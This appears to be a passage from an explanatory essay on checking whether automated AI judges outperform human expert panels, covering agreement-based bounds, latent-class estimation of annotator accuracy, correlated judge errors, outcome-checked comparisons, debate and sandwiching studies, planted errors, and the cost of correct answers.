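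Both assumptions held. When one worker was right, another was right 85.0% of the time about colour and 58.6% about shape, both slightly higher than workers' overall accuracy. When the combined colour verdict was wrong, both models were always right. When the combined shape verdict was wrong, the strong model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%.

This is weak support for the floor. The shape percentages probably come from only 19 images, since they match 17 and 11 out of 19. The models also apparently learned from generated images with correct labels, so they could not pick up the workers' mistakes. Most judges of expert work learn at least partly from what people have written, so they could pick up people's mistakes.

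The researchers then applied the method to published results from 2015 to 2020 for models that are long obsolete. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence figures use the approximate ceiling.

| Task | Approximate ceiling | Stricter ceiling | Best model's agreement with combined labels | Confidence that it beats the average annotator |
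|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Sentence pairs, three classes | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

With the approximate ceiling, the result for sentence pairs looks decisive, partly because that test has 10,000 items. The stricter ceiling gives only about 70% confidence for sentence pairs and none for two-class sentiment. The approximate ceiling is defensible here because the annotators came from large pools and no position on the panel should have been systematically better than another. The floor is more doubtful, because these models had trained on labels from similar annotators.

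### When the assumptions fail

The judge's errors must be reasonably different from the panel's, and we cannot tell from agreement figures whether they are. For example, three experts might all be right on the same 70% of items. On the other 30%, two of them share a misconception and give the same wrong answer, while the third is right. If each pair makes these shared errors equally often, each expert is right on 80% of items and any two experts agree on 80%, so the approximate ceiling is 89.4%.

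Suppose a developer trains a judge on the majority's verdicts, and it learns the misconception perfectly. It matches the majority on every item, so its supposed floor is 100%. With about 400 items, the developer could use the calculation to certify with 95% confidence that this judge is better than the average expert, but it is right on only 70% of items, ten points below the average expert. Using the stricter ceiling of 93.1% would only raise the number of items needed to about 900.

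Random guessing would have been right on half the items the majority got wrong, but this judge was right on none of them. An assumption that seems mild for a judge unconnected to the panel is much less safe for one trained to imitate the panel.

A model trained to mimic experts can also outperform them, as Goldberg found in a 1970 paper cited by Xu, Walder and Xu. This can happen when the model filters out the experts' independent errors.

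A perfect judge can also fail. In the earlier panel, the experts were all wrong on the same 10% of items and each right 90% of the time on the rest. They agreed on 83.8% of items, which puts the ceiling at 91.5%, although each expert is right only 81% of the time. A perfect judge would match the majority of three such experts on 87.5% of items and the majority of an unlimited number on 90%, both below the ceiling. With three experts, it passes only if their shared blind spot covers less than about 6% of items.

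Both assumptions hold for the perfect judge in this case, so the mathematics is sound. Failing the test isn't evidence that a judge is no better than the experts. A judge that shares the blind spot but makes no other mistakes would match the majority on 97.5% of items and pass. It is better than the average expert, but its accuracy is 90%, well below its supposed floor.

The 2023 version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* warns that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude. A misconception they learned from the same textbook would have much the same effect. The paper recommends checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but a small set may not be enough. The floor depends on the items that the majority gets wrong, which are only 10.4% of the total for three independent experts who are each 80% accurate. If a judge is right on 70% of those items,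 it would take about 37 of them to show convincingly that the true figure is above half, which means about 350 items with known answers in total. Anyone who has that many can compare the judge's accuracy with the experts' directly.

### Estimating each expert's accuracy from agreement

An older approach estimates accuracies instead of bounding them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. In their model, each observer has a personal error rate for each possible true answer. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

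1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict.
2. Estimate each expert's error rates as if those answers were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the more accurate experts.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a formula that needs no repetition. Convert each expert's accuracy p into a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for perfection. If errors are independent, then for any two experts

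a_A × a_B = 2 × (agreement between A and B) − 1.

Call the right-hand side e_AB. Three experts give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for expert A is

a_A = √(e_AB × e_AC / e_BC).

If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the values of e are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So a_A is 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (This version, unlike Dawid and Skene's model, assumes that an expert is equally accurate on both kinds of item.) The figures would fit equally well if the three were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method also has to assume that the experts are generally better than chance.

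This approach is much more sensitive than the ceiling and floor. When each pair of three independent experts agrees on 68% of items, the formula gives every expert an accuracy of exactly 80%. A perfect judge agrees with each expert on 80% of items, and the formula gives it an accuracy of 100%, using only comparisons with single experts. This requires a stronger assumption, that once we know the right answer to an item, knowing one expert's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model "a simplified version of reality" but also a "workhorse" of its field.

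The panel with the 10% blind spot breaks this assumption, and the estimates go badly wrong.

| | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 81% | 91% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 88% |
| Judge with the experts' blind spot and no other errors | 90% | 99.9% |

The formula ranks the perfect judge below the experts, because items that everyone gets wrong look exactly like items that everyone gets right.

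Panels of AI judges have a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The models were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These figures imply that two of the models agree on about 93.5% of pairs. From that agreement rate, the formula would give an accuracy of about 97%, which implies less than half of their actual error rate.

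### Allowing for shared errors

Yes-or-no verdicts from three experts are not enough to test whether their errors are independent. The verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's model has seven unknowns: each expert's accuracy on each of the two kinds of item, and how common each kind is. Estimating these takes all seven numbers, which leaves none for estimating shared errors. With a fourth expert, there would be 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

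Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a reliable reference test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests may err together because they measure the same biomarker or are all less sensitive in mild cases. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that ignoring such dependence biases the estimates. The estimates were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth, which also supports using Dawid and Skene's method for expert panels. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, examined models with an extra term for each pair of tests that tend to err together. When they did not know in advance which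 pairs these were, they used a statistical method that shrinks unnecessary terms.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) adapt such models to AI judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They add a term for each pair of judges that measures how much the two tend to vote together beyond what the right answer explains. This tendency can be stronger for some right answers than for others. They prove that in some cases, even though every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges there are. This happens because most of the judges sometimes err together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method given the true pattern of dependence makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. In practice, researchers have to estimate that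 pattern, but the new models did outperform the older methods on three real tasks with six AI judges.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It separates the correlations between judges' scores into a few underlying factors, then treats one factor as quality and the others as biases. The CARE-Tensor version was more accurate than Dawid and Skene's method on each of six classification and preference datasets. On two of these, which covered the helpfulness and safety of AI answers, Dawid and Skene's method was right only 55% of the time, while a plain majority vote was right 70%, so a poor model of the judges' errors can be worse than no model. But "accuracy" here mostly means agreement with human labels, so the results cannot show whether CARE would correct a mistake that people also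 make.

CARE also has to identify which factor is quality. By default, it assumes that quality is the factor with the strongest overall influence on the judges' scores. But a misconception shared by a whole profession could easily have a stronger influence on some topics. And if quality and a bias affect every judge in the same proportions, they act as a single factor that no analysis of the scores can separate. Where the default assumption may fail, Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest alternatives, including the use of a small set of human-rated items.

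Known answers can also be used to measure how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses them to estimate each judge's typical mistakes on items of similar difficulty. It then simulates judges who make those mistakes independently and compares the accuracy of their majority vote with that of the real judges. If the real vote is less accurate, the gap reflects shared errors that the items' difficulty does not explain.

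Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method. They tried this on eight datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 trusted answers per group of items, and the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. As with adjudication, trusted answers can expose a shared error only if their source does not make the same error.

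## Judges checked against answers from outside the panel

Researchers were comparing human judges with formulas, and checking both against recorded outcomes, long before language models existed. In 1928, an Illinois study followed 3,000 prisoners released on parole. A simple count of 21 favourable or unfavourable facts about each prisoner predicted failures on parole much better than three prison psychiatrists did, although the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting successes. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later covered 136. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of these, the human judges in eight, and the two were about equal in the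 other 64. The human judges had more information than the formula in most of the studies.

Those formulas mostly relied on earlier research into what predicts the outcome. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted only to experts' judgments could be more accurate than the experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' recorded diagnoses, which he had not used to fit the formulas.

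| Correlation with the recorded diagnosis | Psychologists | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Ratings of all 29 averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist each one modeled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

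The formulas won because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same questionnaire differently on different days, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. A formula removes it, but also loses any real skill that a weighted sum cannot express. In Goldberg's data, the average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the formula's. If everything the formula missed had been noise, the psychologist's correlation with the diagnosis would have been 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. It was actually 0.28, so the skill that the formula missed made up for a little over half of the accuracy lost to inconsistency. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists had already cancelled most of the noise, so a formula could not improve on the average.

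Without the recorded diagnoses, nobody could have known that the formulas were better. Goldberg also looked for a way to find the best psychologist without the diagnoses, but agreement with the group was not a reliable guide. Psychologists who agreed closely with the group's average had formulas about as accurate as that average. Those who agreed less had formulas much better or much worse than it. Choosing the judge closest to the panel would therefore have been safe, but could have missed the best one.

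The recorded diagnoses were human judgments too, and some may not have been fully independent. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups as "uncontaminated", which presumably means the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnosis. The formulas did better in two of these three groups, but in the largest, with 181 patients, the psychologists scored 0.20 and the formulas 0.13.

### Predicting the results of research

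*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt et al., 2024) reports a similar comparison between 15 language models and 171 neuroscientists. Each of the 200 test cases paired the abstract of a recent paper with a coherent version in which the findings had been changed. The models picked the original 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. The neuroscientists' accuracy rose to 66.2% when only the answers for which they rated their own expertise highest were counted.

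An agreement score would have hidden most of this 18-point lead in accuracy. If all errors were independent, two neuroscientists would agree on about 54% of cases, and a model would agree with a neuroscientist on about 58%, a difference of about five points before rounding.

The models' mistakes also had little in common with the experts'. The correlation between what models and experts found difficult was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If these models had formed a panel, they would have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes.

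The score does not show how the models reached their answers. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the same test, which suggests that the models exploit statistical patterns in a way quite unlike human reading.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of experts agreeing without being right. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs of ideas for solving the same AI research problem, predicting which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their predictions were checked against published results. Individual experts matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

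The 75.1% is also inflated because each expert's own vote helped form the majority. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. An automated judge that copied the experts' majority would have agreed with it perfectly but been right on 22 of the 45 pairs.

Wen and colleagues' AI system was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%. With so few pairs, its lead over the experts could be luck, but the system also got 77% right on a full set of 1,585 pairs. Its underlying model was close to chance before it was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Because it was trained on results instead of expert opinion, it was less likely to pick up the experts' biases. The experts apparently favored mathematical complexity, which often led them to choose the more complex idea when it had failed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative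 Idea Evaluation* (2026), a much smaller model reached 77.1% on a similar task after training on past results.

AI does not always outperform experts when real outcomes supply the answers. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The best models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but the experts were much better at recognising which results they could predict. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy was about 20% however predictable they thought the result was. In *Edustories* (2026), most of the language models did worse than every expert at predicting how real classroom interventions turned out.

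| Task | Source of the answers | Experts right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience findings | Published results | 63% | 81% |
| Better of two AI research ideas | Benchmark results | 49% (majority of five) | 64% |
| Experiments in the natural sciences | Published results | about 20% | 14–26% |
| Classroom interventions | What happened to the pupils | 57–64% | 46–58% |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a series of research decisions by their results. Experts and models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same AI coding agent carried out everyone's instructions. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The study tests AI as a researcher, not as a judge, but choosing the next experiment depends on judging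 the results of the last one.

### People assisted by AI

The results so far are for AI systems working alone. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who could question an unreliable model raised their accuracy on exam questions from 57% to 75%. In a second task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it, and assistance raised their accuracy by as much as 36 points.

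The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task. The results leave out one participant per task who was more accurate unaided than the model.

Participants may have improved on the exam questions without judging the model's answers. *Confirmation bias* re-analyzes the conversations and finds that participants were right more often when they had asked the model less. This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

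A rough calculation shows how effective that could be. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% unaided. If they instead accepted the model's answers to the questions they didn't know, and 66% of those answers were right, they would score 81%, which is more than they actually scored. But this strategy provides no oversight on the questions where people most need it, and as models improve, it amounts to believing whatever they say.

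A new experiment in the same paper showed this problem. Its 106 participants answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, and domain experts had checked the answer key. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to investigate. Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, so neither group did better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

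In debate, a more elaborate form of assistance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in a series of experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, so they had an answer key. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, their accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

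This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group's figures match 38 correct answers out of 92 at the start and 53 at the end, which gives the final accuracy a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. With two options, a group that started at 41% and then guessed at random would be expected to rise to 50%. The adviser group started at 51%, so it had less room for this kind of improvement.

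Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, although that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight methods, in which debate did best but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

Studies without an answer key cannot measure accuracy in this way. EduPanel, the study of teaching videos, could only compare assisted experts' judgments with other expert opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with no correct answers, so it could show which arguments persuaded a judge but not whether the judge was right.

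### Planted errors

Researchers can also create correct answers by inserting known flaws into real work, such as a changed figure in a financial report or a reversed conclusion in a medical summary, and recording who finds them. Luo and colleagues used a version of this method when they altered abstracts, as did Huang and colleagues in most of the hidden tests they gave their fact-checking specialists. A judge can then get credit for finding a planted flaw even if every expert on the panel misses it. Researchers also have to count false alarms, or a judge could score perfectly by objecting to everything.

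The main doubt is whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Suppose a judge finds 16 of 20 planted errors in a set of reports, along with 12 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the judge found 80% of them, and the reports contained about 15. If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the reports contained about 30, and the judge missed about 18.

An inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one because it clashes with the text around it. Luo and colleagues checked for clues in the wording by showing models only the altered sentences. The models did much worse, so the wording alone had not revealed the answers. The models did about as well on cases altered by GPT-4 as on those altered by neuroscientists, which suggests that who made the changes mattered little. But neither check compares inserted errors with natural ones.

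Planted errors also cannot reveal a misconception shared by the people who plant them. Before doctors accepted that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, someone planting errors in an article about ulcers might have inserted that claim as an error, and a judge that correctly accepted it would have been marked wrong.

### The cost of correct answers

Outside answers are expensive. The 405 questions in SciPredict took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 each. One way to save money is to let an automated judge mark most of the work and obtain outside answers for only a small sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. In a sample of 500, it passes 79%, but only 72% of the sampled answers are correct. The judge therefore overstates the score by about seven points, and the model's real score is probably about 73%.

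*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved a limit on how much a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of correct answers needed for an evaluation. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, even the best unbiased method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many correct answers as it would without the judge. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so at least half of the correct answers are still needed, however many verdicts the judge gives.

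The next table shows the formula's results for a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, assuming the judge's errors are independent of the model's.

| Judge's accuracy | Correct answers needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 830 |
| 90% | about 610 |
| 95% | about 390 |
| 98% | about 190 |

The saving shrinks when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. If a judge is right 90% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the model, it passes every answer and saves nothing.

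In Dorner and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, as when a program can run code to check whether it works, the saving can be larger.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge would get right, and some that it would get wrong. The model loses a point for each of these extra correct answers because it contradicts the judge's, so the best model ranks last. The mathematics also applies to human judges who sometimes err.

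Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judging is not always easier than answering. Experts marked 1,200 AI answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers then separated the questions each automated judge could answer from those it could not. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

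| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An overall agreement score would have averaged over this difference. Models newer than GPT-4o can answer more of these questions, but people most need help judging work at the limit of what models can do.

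Krumdick and colleagues used expert consensus as the standard in this study and left out the 14% of cases without a clear consensus. But the experts could see a worked solution, which makes shared errors less likely than on an ordinary panel.

The reference answers have to be right. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave the judges wrong ones, average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for judges with no reference. AI-written answers that people had verified worked almost as well as expert-written ones (0.61 versus 0.69). Experts may therefore not have to write every answer themselves, but they do have to check them, because 15 of 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

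### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Goldberg intended his method for cases where nobody knows the right diagnosis. He argued that if formulas beat psychologists in cases where the diagnosis is known, they should also beat them where it is unknown. This is reasonable because psychologists are presumably just as inconsistent when nobody can check them. An automated judge whose advantage comes from consistency should likewise keep that advantage on tasks nobody can check, along with any misconceptions it copied from the experts.

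Wen and colleagues' system has a different advantage, since it learned from thousands of past results. Tasks that can't be checked provide no such results, so the system would have to apply what it learned from tasks that can. It was right on 63.6% of unpublished research ideas, compared with 77% on the main test. Those ideas still came from AI research, and accuracy could fall further in a different field.

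Checkable tasks also tend to be unusually simple. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) points out that the problems Meehl studied had few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers scored predictions only on average. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise chose research tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. Deciding what a set of conflicting experiments implies has none of these features.

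Good performance does not always carry over from one task to another, even when both have checkable answers. On Luo and colleagues' neuroscience test, models were more accurate when they were more confident. This was not true on SciPredict, although the two studies used different models and measured confidence differently. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer another question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferable benefit, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

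A more useful test would use tasks of increasing difficulty and keep the answers hidden until everyone had given a verdict. If a judge still outperformed the experts on questions it could not answer itself, that would be some reason to trust it on slightly harder tasks without an answer key. For forecasts and research proposals, the answers may arrive later, so researchers can record verdicts now and score them then. This method won't work for a legal essay that could deserve either a 1 or a 7, because no later result will settle its grade.
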